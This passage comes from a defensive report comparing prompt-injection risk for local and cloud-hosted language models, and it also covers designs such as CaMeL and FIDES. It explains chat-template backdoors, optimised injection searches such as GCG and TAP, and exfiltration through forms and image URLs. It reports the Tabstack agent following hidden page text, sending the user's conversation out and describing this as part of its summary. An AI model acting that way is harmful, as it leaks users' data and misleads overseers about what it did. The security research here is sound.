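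A template can also be malicious. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes one that checks the user's latest message for a trigger phrase. When it finds the phrase, it inserts the attacker's text as a system message ahead of the developer's own system prompt. The change takes fewer than ten lines in a file that may have hundreds. Because it leaves the weights untouched, a user who verified only the weights would miss it.

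### Shorter contexts and different defaults

Hosts also limit how much text a model can read. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied hosted open-weight models in late 2025 and found that providers of the same model differed in context length, supported interfaces and error handling, among other things. They argue that a model's name is therefore too coarse to identify a hosted service, which they define by eight properties, including the provider and the time of measurement. They list context truncation as one risk of choosing a provider but did not measure its effect on injection.

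The effect of a shorter context limit should depend on which text the software removes. Suppose an email assistant has a system prompt that forbids it to act on requests in emails, and the inbox is too long for the context window. If the software drops the oldest text, it might remove the rule and keep the injection. If it cuts the end of a long email instead, it might remove an injection at the bottom, and the attack would fail. A shorter limit could therefore raise or lower the injection rate, and a test with short documents would not detect the change.

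Default system prompts matter because many developers never replace them. *When AI Meets the Web* (2025) compared the system prompts of real website chatbots with public templates. Of those prompts, 76% contained more than four-fifths of a known template, and 31% were exact copies. If two hosting programs come with different defaults, many of their users will probably run different system prompts as a result. A system prompt's wording can have a large effect, as it did on GPT-4's separation score in the SEP test.

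A different default temperature can help a persistent attacker even if the rate per attempt stays the same. Suppose that at temperature zero an injection always works in 10% of scenarios and never in the others, so sending it ten times doesn't help. If a higher temperature gives it a 10% chance on every attempt in every scenario, ten attempts succeed at least once in 65% of scenarios.

### Has anyone compared two hosts?

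No published study appears to have run the same weights and the same attacks on two hosts and compared the injection rates. The claim that location has no effect therefore rests on the argument above and on indirect evidence.

*Same Bytes, Different Authority* comes closest to testing this. It repeated part of its experiment with a second inference engine, the software that runs the model, and again found that reserved tokens helped the attacker. This suggests that the vulnerability did not come from a quirk of one engine. But the repeat checked only which of two encodings helped the attacker more, and it changed the engine rather than the host.

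Kurakin and colleagues showed that open-weight models can be highly vulnerable on professionally run servers, but they did not attack the same models anywhere else. The two products that Brave attacked differed in far more than location. *Local models do not stop data exfiltration*, by the security vendor PromptArmor, lists 20 vulnerabilities the company found in AI applications and reports that none stemmed from where the model ran. PromptArmor chose the examples itself, and a list of successful attacks gives no success rate for either kind of host.

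Researchers sometimes don't specify the host. *When Refusals Fail* (2025), for example, used several models through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers. Two runs of an experiment like this could use different hosts, and a reader could not separate the hosts' effects.

### Designing the missing test

A controlled test would load the same weights file on both hosts and verify it with a checksum. The researchers would convert each scenario and its injection into tokens once and send the same token sequence to both hosts, because the hosts might tokenize the same text differently. They would fix the sampling settings, turn off all filters, use simulated tools that return identical results, and score every outcome with the same program. They would also alternate between the hosts so that a software update partway through the test could not affect only one host's results.

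If a commercial endpoint did not accept tokens or reveal its weights, the researchers could only check whether its replies were statistically consistent with those from the original weights. Li and colleagues point to an existing method for this, model equality testing, which compares samples of text from the two sources.

The number of attempts depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. For two independent groups with true success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the usual formula for the number on each host is

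$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm when the rates are equal, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference when it exists. For rates of 10% and 12%,

$$n \approx \frac{7.84 \times (0.09 + 0.1056)}{0.02^2} \approx 3{,}800$$

Distinguishing an injection rate of 10% from one of 20% would take about 200 attempts on each host, but distinguishing 10% from 11% would take about 14,700. InjecAgent has 1,054 cases and the full AgentDojo benchmark has 949, so one pass through either would not be enough to detect a difference of two percentage points between independent groups.

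The attempts also have to be independent, but attempts at the same scenario tend to have the same result. If the researchers made 38 attempts at each of 100 scenarios, with a modest correlation of 0.1 between attempts at the same scenario, the 3,800 attempts would provide only about as much information as 800 independent ones. Adding new scenarios is therefore more useful than repeating existing ones.

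Pairing makes the test more efficient. If both hosts face the same injections, the researchers can compare the number that succeed only on the first host with the number that succeed only on the second, and ignore the rest. Kaya used this method for the Llama result. Of the 400 jailbreak prompts, 54 worked only on the original and 13 only on the 4-bit copy. If the two hosts disagreed on 5% of injections, about 980 pairs would be enough to detect a difference of two percentage points. The researchers should first run the whole set twice on one host to measure how often the results differ when nothing has changed.

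A small test will usually miss a small difference, so finding none would not show that the rates are equal. The researchers should decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, say two percentage points, and check whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within two points of zero. If both true rates were 10%, this would take about 3,900 independent attempts on each host, or fewer if the same attacks were paired across hosts.

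After testing identical settings, they could change one setting at a time on one of the hosts, such as the precision of the weights, the tokenizer option, the context limit or the system prompt. They should also let an adaptive attacker work against each version separately, because in the forged-tag experiments a gap of nearly 60 points could mostly disappear when the attacker changed the spelling.

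## Why do local and cloud deployments still show different rates?

People who move from a provider's API to a laptop usually change models too, because they can't download Claude or GPT-5 and the largest open-weight models need more memory than a laptop has. In a test of laptop and cloud deployments, injections would therefore probably succeed more often on the laptops, even if location had no effect.

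### Five models, one set of documents

In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) had five models turn industrial documents into structured records, for example a supplier's safety sheet into a hazard summary. Each attack was an instruction to falsify a value, leave something out, ignore part of the task, break the required format or reveal confidential information. They hid it in the document or added it to the end of the prompt. A program then searched each record for text showing that the attack had worked.

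| Model | Access | Weights | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open-weight | 7 billion | 89.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Open-weight | 8 billion | 85.5% |
| Mistral 7B | Open-weight | 7 billion | 83.8% |
| GPT-4o | API | Not published | 55.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | API | Not published | 10.7% |

The open-weight models average 86% and the API models 33%, but these are not necessarily the rates for local and cloud models. Watson and colleagues don't say what hardware the open-weight models ran on, and it could have been a rented server. They also did not run any model on two hosts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of location. The two API models differ by 45 percentage points, which location cannot explain because both run in the cloud. That gap is larger than the 28 points between GPT-4o and Mistral 7B.

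Differences in model size, age and training are more likely explanations than hosting location. The open-weight models are small and date from 2023 or 2024. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, so age can't explain why it did better than Llama 3.1 8B. The Claude model is newer than the other four, though its exact version is uncertain because the paper calls it Claude 4.6 Sonnet in one place and Claude Sonnet 5 in another. With only five models, the study cannot separate the effects of size, age and training.

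The choice of attacks also affected the gap. GPT-4o followed every instruction to falsify a value, and even the Claude model followed 45% of them, but it followed at most 5% of any other kind of attack. Watson and colleagues suggest that these instructions resemble ordinary corrections. Half of the attempts put the instruction at the end of the prompt, where a user's own correction might appear. These succeeded more often (73.2%) than those hidden in a document (57.0%).

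A commercial API may also add settings that the open-weight models lack. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which tested models on a graduate economics exam, accessed them all through an online gateway. Its author argues that running only the open-weight models locally would contaminate the comparison, because the closed ones would still have their providers' defaults. *LogJack* (2026), a test of injections in server logs, also used cloud services for both open-weight and closed models. Using the cloud for every model removes the difference between laptop and cloud, but each provider may still have its own defaults.

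### How much does size matter?

Cisco's *How safe are gpt-oss-safeguard models* compares two sizes of the open-weight model gpt-oss without filters. Single-message attacks succeeded 14.2% of the time against the version with 20 billion weights and 7.2% against the one with 120 billion. When the attacker could continue the conversation, the rates were 79.6% and 61.2%. Cisco combined jailbreaks with prompt injections, so these figures describe general resistance to manipulation. The company also sells a product for protecting such models.

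Larger models are not always safer, though. In INFUSE, a benchmark for command-line agents, Nguyen and colleagues found that GPT-5 Nano, a small model, was compromised in 8.4% of runs, compared with 26.3% for the full GPT-5 and 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Users cannot download any of these models, so rates vary this much even among cloud deployments.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya et al., 2026) tested 13 models on injections found in real web pages. Smaller models followed up to 8% of the injections when they received pages as plain text, but the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the pages kept their structural cues. The rates may be low partly because most of the injections came from a few simple, repeated templates. How often a model follows injections can therefore depend on how an application prepares web pages as well as on the model's size, and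 a laptop program and a cloud service may prepare them differently.

### The 95% figure for "local models"

In October 2025, Jacek Migdal's article for the software company Quesma, *The security paradox of local LLMs* (2025), reached the front page of the forum Hacker News. It reported that local models complied with malicious prompts up to 95% of the time. Migdal had tested one model, gpt-oss-20b, for a contest in which OpenAI invited people to find the model's faults.

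The prompt was a request for a small web server with an extra feature that would let a visitor run code on it. It described this backdoor as a harmless surprise and included an instruction not to mention it. The model wrote the backdoor in 95% of 100 attempts with the best wording and in 86% of 800 attempts with other wordings. A different attack, which began with a rapid quiz to distract the model, succeeded 43.5% of the time.

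Migdal compared these results only with what he calls limited spot checks on GPT-5. GPT-5 appeared to resist the backdoor prompt but was vulnerable to the quiz attack too, though at a lower rate, which he doesn't give. He did not run gpt-oss-20b on two hosts, or say where he ran it. He describes how an attacker could plant such prompts in documentation that a coding assistant reads, but gives no success rate for attacks delivered that way.

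His explanation is also about the model. He blames weaker reasoning, poorer alignment and less safety training, all of which would stay the same if the model ran on a cloud server. But the article's title and conclusions refer to local models, and other sites repeated that wording. *Local LLMs Show 95% Vulnerability to Backdoor Injection Attacks in Security Research*, jakozaur's summary on a news aggregator, describes models "running on user devices" as significantly more vulnerable than leading commercial ones.

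Some readers noticed the problem, including a Hacker News commenter called Gormo, who asked what the hosting environment had to do with it. Willison thought the fact that small models are weaker was not very interesting for security, because developers should assume that a determined attacker can inject instructions into any model. That is sensible advice for designing a system, but someone choosing between two models would still want to know which one fails less often.

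Calling gpt-oss-20b a local model is misleading. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) describes both gpt-oss models as suited to consumer hardware, but Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI launches red teaming* lists cloud services such as AWS and Together AI, as well as programs for personal computers, as places to run them.

AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, records that gpt-oss-20b on Together AI, one of those cloud services, passed 159 of 168 tests with injections embedded in other text, a failure rate of 5.4%. Migdal's test of the same weights used different attacks with different goals, so the almost 18-fold difference between its 95% and this rate does not show that the cloud is safer. Shilov and colleagues' results for this model also varied with the attack, from 0% with static attacks to 95% with a trained attacker.

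### A two-by-two example

Suppose researchers attack a small model and a large one, each of which can run on a laptop or in the cloud. Laptop users mostly choose the small model, and cloud customers mostly choose the large one. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

| Invented example | Laptops | Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 360 of 900 attacks succeed (40%) | 40 of 100 succeed (40%) |
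| Large model | 10 of 100 succeed (10%) | 90 of 900 succeed (10%) |
| Both models | 370 of 1,000 succeed (37%) | 130 of 1,000 succeed (13%) |

Each model has the same rate on both hosts, but the laptops' overall rate is almost three times the cloud's. If $w$ is the share of attacks on a host that target the small model, that host's overall rate is

$$R = w\,r_{\text{small}} + (1-w)\,r_{\text{large}}$$

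When each model's rate is the same on both hosts, the gap between the overall rates is

$$R_{\text{laptop}} - R_{\text{cloud}} = (w_{\text{laptop}} - w_{\text{cloud}})(r_{\text{small}} - r_{\text{large}}) = 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.24$$

The whole gap of 24 percentage points comes from the choice of model. Laptops could even have a real advantage that does not show up in the overall rates. If both models' rates were five points lower on laptops, at 35% and 5%, the laptops' overall rate would still be 32%.

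Researchers can avoid this mistake by comparing each model's rates on the two hosts, or by giving both hosts the same mix of models. If each host in the table had equal numbers of attacks on the two models, both would have a rate of 25%.

Watson and colleagues' data cannot support such a comparison, because each model has a result for only one setting. Nobody outside the providers can run GPT-4o or Claude on a laptop to fill the gap. Researchers could fill all four cells with gpt-oss, although the larger version needs a powerful machine.

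The misleading averages are still useful to someone deciding whether to replace a cloud assistant with a laptop one, because that person is choosing between two complete packages and wants to know how often each will fail. *Wrong and More Confident* similarly defends testing models as providers serve them, because that is how most people use them. But it would be a mistake to conclude from the averages that moving either package to the other host would change its failure rate.

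### Filters around the model

A provider can run classifiers beside its model to catch injections. If a share $m$ of injections gets past the filter, and the model follows a share $f$ of those, the whole system's injection rate is

$$R_{\text{system}} = m \times f$$

A filter's catch rate alone does not show how much protection it adds. Suppose a model follows 20% of injections and a filter stops 80%. If the filter is equally likely to stop injections the model would follow and ones it would ignore, the success rate falls to 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. But if it stops only injections the model would have ignored, the rate stays at 20%.

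People who host their own models can add filters too. Meta's Prompt Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models for checking the inputs and outputs of other systems, are both free to download. Cisco tested the gpt-oss-safeguard models as chat models, a use OpenAI doesn't recommend. Single-message attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time against the smaller model and 12.3% against the larger, more often than against the standard versions. These results don't show how well the models work as filters.

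A provider still has some advantages. It can keep its classifier private, which makes it harder for an attacker to practise against, and it may learn from attacks on many customers. Cisco also points out that OpenAI can revoke access to models behind its API. Revoking an attacker's access can stop them from practising there, but it is less useful during an indirect injection, because the model is running under the victim's account.

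Neither local nor cloud deployment guarantees good filtering. The adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* usually got past the classifiers, including Model Armor, a commercial filter from Google. Some cloud customers may have no injection filter, or may not know whether they have one. A fair comparison would use the same filters on both deployments or switch them off, as Kurakin and colleagues did with Gemini.

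### Updates and frozen copies

A provider can change a hosted model, or the filters around it, without telling its customers. Li and colleagues note that a model with the same name can behave differently at different times. A customer who measured an injection rate in January may therefore be using a different system in June.

Model updates often help, because newer models tend to resist injection better. But GPT-5.5 did worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's own test, so customers can't assume that every update makes them safer.

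Customers can detect some changes to a hosted model from outside. *KBF* (2026) identifies a hosted model by the limits of its knowledge. In a comparison with older methods, it distinguished genuine endpoints from substitutes in every trial, across five models and six variations in settings such as the prompt and temperature. A customer could use such a test to discover that a provider had swapped the model, and then measure the injection rate again.

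A local copy changes only when its owner changes it. With the same settings, a fixed set of attacks will have the same expected success rate next year, which makes test results easier to trust and faults easier to reproduce. But an injection that works today will also keep working. The owner has to notice new attacks, find better weights or filters, and install them, whereas a provider can do this for all its customers at once.

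### Practising on downloaded weights

An attacker who knows that a target uses an open-weight model can download the same weights and practise attacks on a separate copy, whether the target runs the model on a laptop or in a data centre. The relevant difference is therefore between open and closed weights, although people often describe it as one between local and cloud deployments.

With the weights, an attacker can search for tokens that make a chosen reply more likely. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* writes this search as

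$$x_{\text{adv}}^* = \arg\max_{x_{\text{adv}}} P_\theta\big(y^* \mid C(x_{\text{fixed}}, x_{\text{adv}})\big)$$

Here $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the attacker's text, and $x_{\text{fixed}}$ is everything else in the context window. The function $C$ combines them, and $y^*$ is the reply the attacker wants, such as a promise to send an email. The researchers used a method called GCG, which places 15 adjustable tokens on each side of the attacker's request. At each of 800 steps, GCG uses gradients, which estimate how changing each token would affect the probability of $y^*$, to choose promising replacements, and then tests 256 candidates.

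The researchers compared GCG with TAP, a method that needs only the target's replies. TAP uses a second language model to write injections, drops the weakest and revises the rest. On 80 AgentDojo scenarios with the small open-weight model Qwen3-4B, the best version of TAP succeeded 45.2% of the time, compared with 24.1% for the best version of GCG. TAP was also faster. GCG did about as well when the researchers chose its replacement tokens at random instead of using gradients, so access to the weights gave this attack little benefit.

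GPT-5 was much harder to attack. TAP succeeded in at most 4.7% of attempts, although at least one of four independent runs succeeded in 30% of the scenarios. The researchers could not run GCG on GPT-5 because its weights are secret, so they tried text that GCG had developed on other models. That text succeeded less than 1% of the time.

They also chose 20 scenarios in which GCG had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried the same attack text on other models. One version of the attack succeeded 47.5% of the time on Qwen3-4B, 36.0% on the Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights and 29.6% on the one with 235 billion. It succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

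Optimised attacks worked less well on larger and more recent models, but the tests on the larger Qwen models used only attack text developed for the smallest one. An attacker could download the larger models' weights and optimise against them directly. Chen and colleagues' direct attack on Llama 3.3 70B nearly always worked, so size alone does not protect a model. Their test was simpler than AgentDojo, where an agent must make the right tool calls.

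For many attackers, unlimited practice may be more useful than gradients. Someone with a downloaded model can run a method like TAP thousands of times without a provider monitoring them or closing their account. Success also depends on the quality of the model that writes the injections. When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-5 as the attacker, the success rate of one version of TAP against Qwen3-4B fell from 45.2% to 10.7%.

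### Should someone host their own model?

The case against self-hosting an assistant that reads strangers' emails is strong if the alternative is one of the most resistant commercial models. Closed models have the lowest injection rates in independent tests, while the three open-weight models in DeepMind's study resisted poorly even on professional servers. A laptop can usually run only even smaller models. Self-hosting also leaves the user to add filters and keep them up to date, and attackers can test their attacks on the same weights.

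The case is weaker if the alternative is an older or cheaper cloud model. *AutoPI* (2026) ran Qwen3.6-35B, a recent open-weight model, locally and found that static attacks succeeded in 10.4% of AgentDojo scenarios, compared with 4.1% for Claude Haiku 5.5, a hosted model. But the paper also cites 30.7% for GPT-4o mini, an older hosted model. That figure comes from a different setup, so it doesn't support an exact ranking, but it illustrates that cloud hosting is a poor guide to a model's resistance.

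Self-hosting also allows some defences that a closed API does not. Microsoft's *OpenAI's open-source model gpt-oss on Azure AI Foundry and Windows AI Foundry* notes that people with the weights can inspect a model's attention patterns for security audits and retrain individual layers. They could also look for signs of injection in the internal vectors, as Gupta and Tembey did, or use a model trained with a defence such as SecPO. These options require skill that many users lack, and someone who runs the weights on a rented server has the same options.

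The confidentiality benefits remain, as Migdal accepts, and for some uses they may outweigh a higher injection rate. A law firm that summarises only its own staff's notes gives outsiders few chances to inject instructions. If it starts adding documents from opposing parties, the model's resistance to injection matters much more.

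## What can an injected model do on a local machine, and what limits the damage on any host?

The harm from a successful injection depends on what the surrounding software does with the model's text, such as running a tool call or displaying a picture. Two laptops running the same model with the same injection rate can therefore expose their owners to very different losses.

### One attack in the cloud and one on a Mac

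The two products Brave attacked in 2026 gave their models very different powers. The cloud product was Tabstack, a Mozilla service that lets AI agents browse the web. Brave's researchers put invisible text on a page they controlled and asked Tabstack to summarise it. The agent followed the hidden instructions instead of writing the summary. It went to an outside site, filled in a form with the user's request and the rest of the conversation, and submitted it to the researchers' server.

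In its written reasoning, the agent described the detour as part of the summary task, and it did not ask the user for confirmation. Tabstack lets developers add a guardrail, a sentence describing how the agent should behave, but it is off by default.

Cotypist, the local product, uses a model on the user's Mac to suggest their next words in any application. An instruction in a local document made it suggest an irrelevant word in a sentence about the weather in London. Brave reports that it could also suggest the user's login details. Cotypist cannot send anything by itself, so a password would reach a stranger this way only if the user pressed Tab to accept the suggestion and then sent the text to someone.

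Mozilla confirmed the Tabstack problem a day after Brave reported it and had a fix by 1 June, and Brave tested it. Cotypist's makers confirmed the problem in their product on 2 June. Both confirmed Brave's account before publication, which matters because Brave's browser competes with Mozilla's Firefox. The damage differed because the models had different tools. A local model in control of a browser could have submitted the same form from the laptop.

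### A chat window that sends data out

Data can leave a local application even if the model has no tool for sending messages. Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models on one's own computer, gained a chat window in July 2025 (Willison, 2025, *Ollama's new app*). The security vendor PromptArmor found that the window rendered any HTML in the model's reply, so a reply could alter the window and load content from the internet.

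PromptArmor's *Unpatched Ollama Vulnerabilities* describes an attack in which a user asks about an online guide that contains an injection in tiny white letters. The model's reply includes HTML that covers the whole application with the attacker's website, where the user may type a password. The fake page remains after the user quits and reopens Ollama.

PromptArmor also found three ways to steal data without a click from the user. In one, the model writes an image's web address that contains private text. When the application tries to display the image in the chat window, it requests that address from the attacker's server, which records the text.

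According to PromptArmor, Ollama did not answer its report of 18 December 2025 or four follow-ups. PromptArmor published the findings on 28 May 2026, and Ollama does not appear to have published a statement about them. PromptArmor's account therefore lacks the kind of confirmation that Brave received from both makers. It is unclear whether the flaws remain.

Applications with cloud models have leaked data in the same way. Superhuman, an email assistant, was summarising a user's recent mail when an injection in one email made it submit the contents of dozens of others, including financial, legal and medical emails, to an attacker's Google Form. Willison explains that Superhuman allowed images from the domain that hosts Google Forms, and a form can record data sent in an image request. The attack did not need the assistant's tool for sending mail. Superhuman fixed the problem.

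PromptArmor argues that developers should fix these leaks in the part of the application that displays the output, for example by showing HTML as plain text. Of the 20 vulnerabilities on its list, nine involved a fault in how output was displayed, and ten involved a fault in a control that should have let a person stop the action. IBM's product had both faults.

### What a local machine protects

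A local model lets its owner keep data away from a model provider, which PromptArmor says can also help an organisation meet legal duties to keep data in a particular region. But a local model isn't necessarily offline. Ollama's application could search the web and load images while the model ran on the user's computer.

Disconnecting the computer from every network closes most of the routes in these examples, because the attacker's fake page cannot load and no image request can leave. An email assistant can work offline only part of the time, since it needs a connection to fetch new mail. A firewall that allows connections only to the mail server would block the image requests, but if the assistant can send messages, it could still send data out through that server.

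An injected model can still give wrong answers when the computer is offline. It can leave a deadline out of a summary or give a false bank account number, and the user may later rely on that answer. It can also put private text into a document that the user sends to someone once the computer is back online.

A model with file tools can overwrite or delete documents without a network connection. A command-line agent often runs under its user's account, so it can change whatever the user can change. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. Giving the agent a separate account with access to only one folder would limit the loss to that folder.

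The damage an injected model can do to files depends more on where its tools run than on where the model runs. PromptArmor's list includes attacks on GitHub and IBM products that downloaded malware to the victim's device and ran it. A cloud model that controls a laptop's command line can damage the laptop just as a local model can.

### Servers that strangers can use

Many people who host their own models leave the server open to the internet, which is a separate risk from prompt injection. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities in Self-Hosted LLM Services*, found 71,249 deployments of 16 common hosting platforms. Of those that responded, 75% accepted requests without a login. Strangers can use the computing power of these servers and, on some, tamper with the models.

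The study also reports that "injection attacks" were possible on 97% of Ollama targets. This seems to mean that a stranger could send prompts straight to the server, so the 97% should not be read as a rate of indirect injection. In an indirect injection, the user's own software delivers the hostile text, and the attacker never connects to the server.

Exposed servers and indirect injections also need different remedies. A password and a firewall protect an exposed server but do not stop an indirect injection, and strangers could still use an open server even if its model ignored every injection.

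Hosting software can also have ordinary security flaws. Red Hot Cyber's *A critical bug in Ollama allows for model replacement attacks* (2025) describes one that let a malicious website read a user's conversations in the desktop application and replace its models. AhnLab's *Ollama Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-7482)* covers another that exposed parts of the program's memory. A patch is available for it, and people who self-host have to install such patches themselves.

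### Removing one of three capabilities

Designers who accept that some injections will succeed can limit what the model can do afterwards. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The email assistant has all three. Ollama's chat window also had them when a user had uploaded documents and asked about a web page, because loading an image is enough to send data out.

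Willison notes that vendors usually fix such attacks by blocking the route by which stolen data leaves. They can't do this for users who combine tools from different sources, since each tool may be safe alone. A tool that reads private files and another that fetches web pages become dangerous when one agent has both.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties unless a person supervises it or there is another reliable check:

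- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to private data or sensitive systems;
- it can change something or communicate externally.

The last property is broader than Willison's because it includes actions such as deleting a file. A session lasts until the agent restarts with an empty context window.

Meta applies the rule to an email assistant that receives a spam message with instructions to forward the user's mail. The designer could let the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, so the spam never reaches the model. Another option is to run the assistant on a test account with no private mail to steal. The third is to let it send messages only to trusted recipients, or only after the user has checked the draft. Most people would probably choose the third design, since an assistant that can't read mail from strangers or has no real mail isn't much use.

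The rule does not cover every harm. Meta says it does not address false information in the agent's reply, and that a user may approve a warning without reading it. In his 2026 talk, reported by Infosecurity Magazine, Fogel said research had already shown attacks working with only two of the properties present. He also described cases where a list of pre-approved commands had helped the attacker because it included every command the attack needed.

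Human approval is a weaker safeguard when the agent can keep asking. If a reviewer misses one harmful request in ten, an agent that makes ten such requests has a 65% chance of getting at least one approved, assuming the decisions are independent. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) simulated a reviewer whose error rate starts at one in ten and rises with fatigue. With no other defence, a fully compromised model got a severe action approved in every simulated episode. When the software refused all requests after the first, this happened in 17% of episodes. The simulation assumed how the reviewer would behave, so these numbers do not estimate how often real people would fail.

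### CaMeL on the email example

The Google DeepMind paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) introduced CaMeL, which tracks individual pieces of data rather than restricting a whole session as the Rule of Two does. An assistant using CaMeL can therefore read a stranger's message and still send mail in the same session.

It extends the two-model design in Willison (2023), *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model plans the work and can call tools but never receives untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's answers by name, such as "email summary 1", without receiving their contents.

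Suppose the user asks the assistant to confirm to Daniel that they will attend the team event, using the reply address in his email. CaMeL would handle this request in the following steps.

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. It has not seen Daniel's email.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it in a variable.
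3. The interpreter gives the email to the quarantined model, which has to return an email address and nothing else.
4. The interpreter records that this address came from the email. CaMeL's name for such records is capabilities, and they can also list who may read a piece of data.
5. Before it sends the message, the interpreter checks the records against a security policy.

The program might look like this:

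```
email = get_latest_email(sender="Daniel")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the reply address", email)
send_email(recipient=address, body="I'll be there.")
```

If an attacker has altered the email, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address. Willison's original design would then send the message to the attacker, a flaw that the CaMeL paper pointed out. A CaMeL policy might allow mail only to addresses the user already trusts. The interpreter finds that this address came from an email and is not on the trusted list, so it blocks the message or asks the user.

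In the older example, the stranger's attempt to get the user's password-reset emails fails earlier. The user has asked only for a summary, so the program fetches the mail, has the quarantined model summarise it, and displays the result. The program has no line that sends mail, and even if the quarantined model obeys the stranger completely, it has no tools and cannot add a line to the program.

This protection works on any host because the interpreter enforces it by checking a record of the data's origin against a written policy. Neither the record nor the policy depends on the model's weights or on the computer that runs them. The block would hold even if a quarantined model obeyed every injection. The protection does require the interpreter, the tools and the policy to be correct, so an attacker who had taken over the computer could get around it.

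Willison (2025) points out in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the quarantined model can be smaller and could run on the user's own machine, with the privileged model in the cloud. The cloud provider would then see the user's request but none of the emails. *CapLite* (2026) runs CaMeL through a local server, with one small model in both roles.

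### What CaMeL costs and leaves out

The CaMeL paper, in passages Willison quotes, claims "strong guarantees against unintended actions and data exfiltration" but also says that prompt injection is not fully solved. Aljumaily and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with provable security, while an undefended system completed 84%.

The seven-point difference doesn't include the work of writing and maintaining the policies. A policy that allows too much protects nobody, but users get into the habit of clicking yes if they are asked for approval too often. Willison, who has two decades of application security experience, says he has trouble thinking through such policies himself.

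The privileged model also has to write code to handle a tool's results before seeing any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, had to add a description of the output format to every tool, and describes this as a modest, one-off job. A request to do whatever Daniel needs for the event is harder to handle, because the right plan depends on an email that the privileged model isn't allowed to read.

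CaMeL does not guarantee that a summary is accurate. An injection can make the quarantined model leave out an urgent message, and the interpreter will display the result because the user asked for a summary. CaMeL also cannot help when the user pastes hostile text into the request itself.

### FIDES and labels that follow the data

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present a similar system from Microsoft called FIDES. Its planner chooses one step at a time, like an ordinary agent, and the software keeps a label on every piece of data. In simplified notation, a label is a pair $(t, R)$, where $t$ is true if the data is trusted and $R$ is the set of people who may read it. Combining two pieces of data gives

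$$(t_1, R_1) \sqcup (t_2, R_2) = (t_1 \wedge t_2,\; R_1 \cap R_2)$$

The result of combining two pieces of data is trusted only if both pieces were, and only people allowed to read both may read it. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one email, and Ben, Carla and Daniel may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of the two.

When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name, much as CaMeL does. Unlike CaMeL's privileged model, the planner may open the variable and read the text. Doing so makes its whole context window untrusted, which limits the tools it can use from then on.

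Suppose the planner reads the stranger's email and follows its instructions, proposing a tool call that forwards the password-reset messages. One policy allows consequential actions, such as sending mail, only if they were decided on in a trusted context. The stranger's email makes the context untrusted, so the software blocks the call. A separate policy allows data to go only to people who may read it. If only an email's sender and recipients may read it, this policy would also block the call, because the stranger neither sent nor received the password-reset messages.

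FIDES also has a compromise for tasks that depend on untrusted text. If the user wants a calendar entry whenever an email proposes a meeting, the planner must act on what the email says. It can get a yes-or-no answer from a quarantined model, which carries one bit. A choice among eight options would carry three bits, since $\log_2 8 = 3$. An attacker could still cause a wrong answer or a false meeting time, but one bit is too little to hold a new instruction.

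### The price of blocking everything

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without policy checks, they counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, they counted none against either, but hiding text in variables helped the agent complete more tasks under the checks. The table shows the share of user tasks completed without an attack.

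| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Average utility across these four environments fell from 84% for the unprotected agent to 50% for FIDES, though Costa and colleagues describe the loss as modest. With a better planner, OpenAI's o1 reasoning model, FIDES recovered some of this utility and completed 68% of the travel tasks. Other losses are deliberate, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent.

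CaMeL's seven-point loss looks much smaller, but the two systems used different policies, so the figures do not show which design is better.

The zero excludes three attacks that AgentDojo recorded as successful against FIDES with the checks on. Costa and colleagues inspected such cases and excluded them because, for example, the policy allowed the action or the attack changed only some text. They also labelled a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's injections appeared in it. A company labelling its own data doesn't have a list of where attacks will appear, and a hostile field it marked as trusted would pass the check.

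FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which covers only direct copying of data. If the agent opens a calendar only when an email mentions an illness, someone who can see the calendar request may infer the illness. Costa and colleagues argue that preventing such leaks as well would rule out too many useful actions.

### A strict check around a weak model

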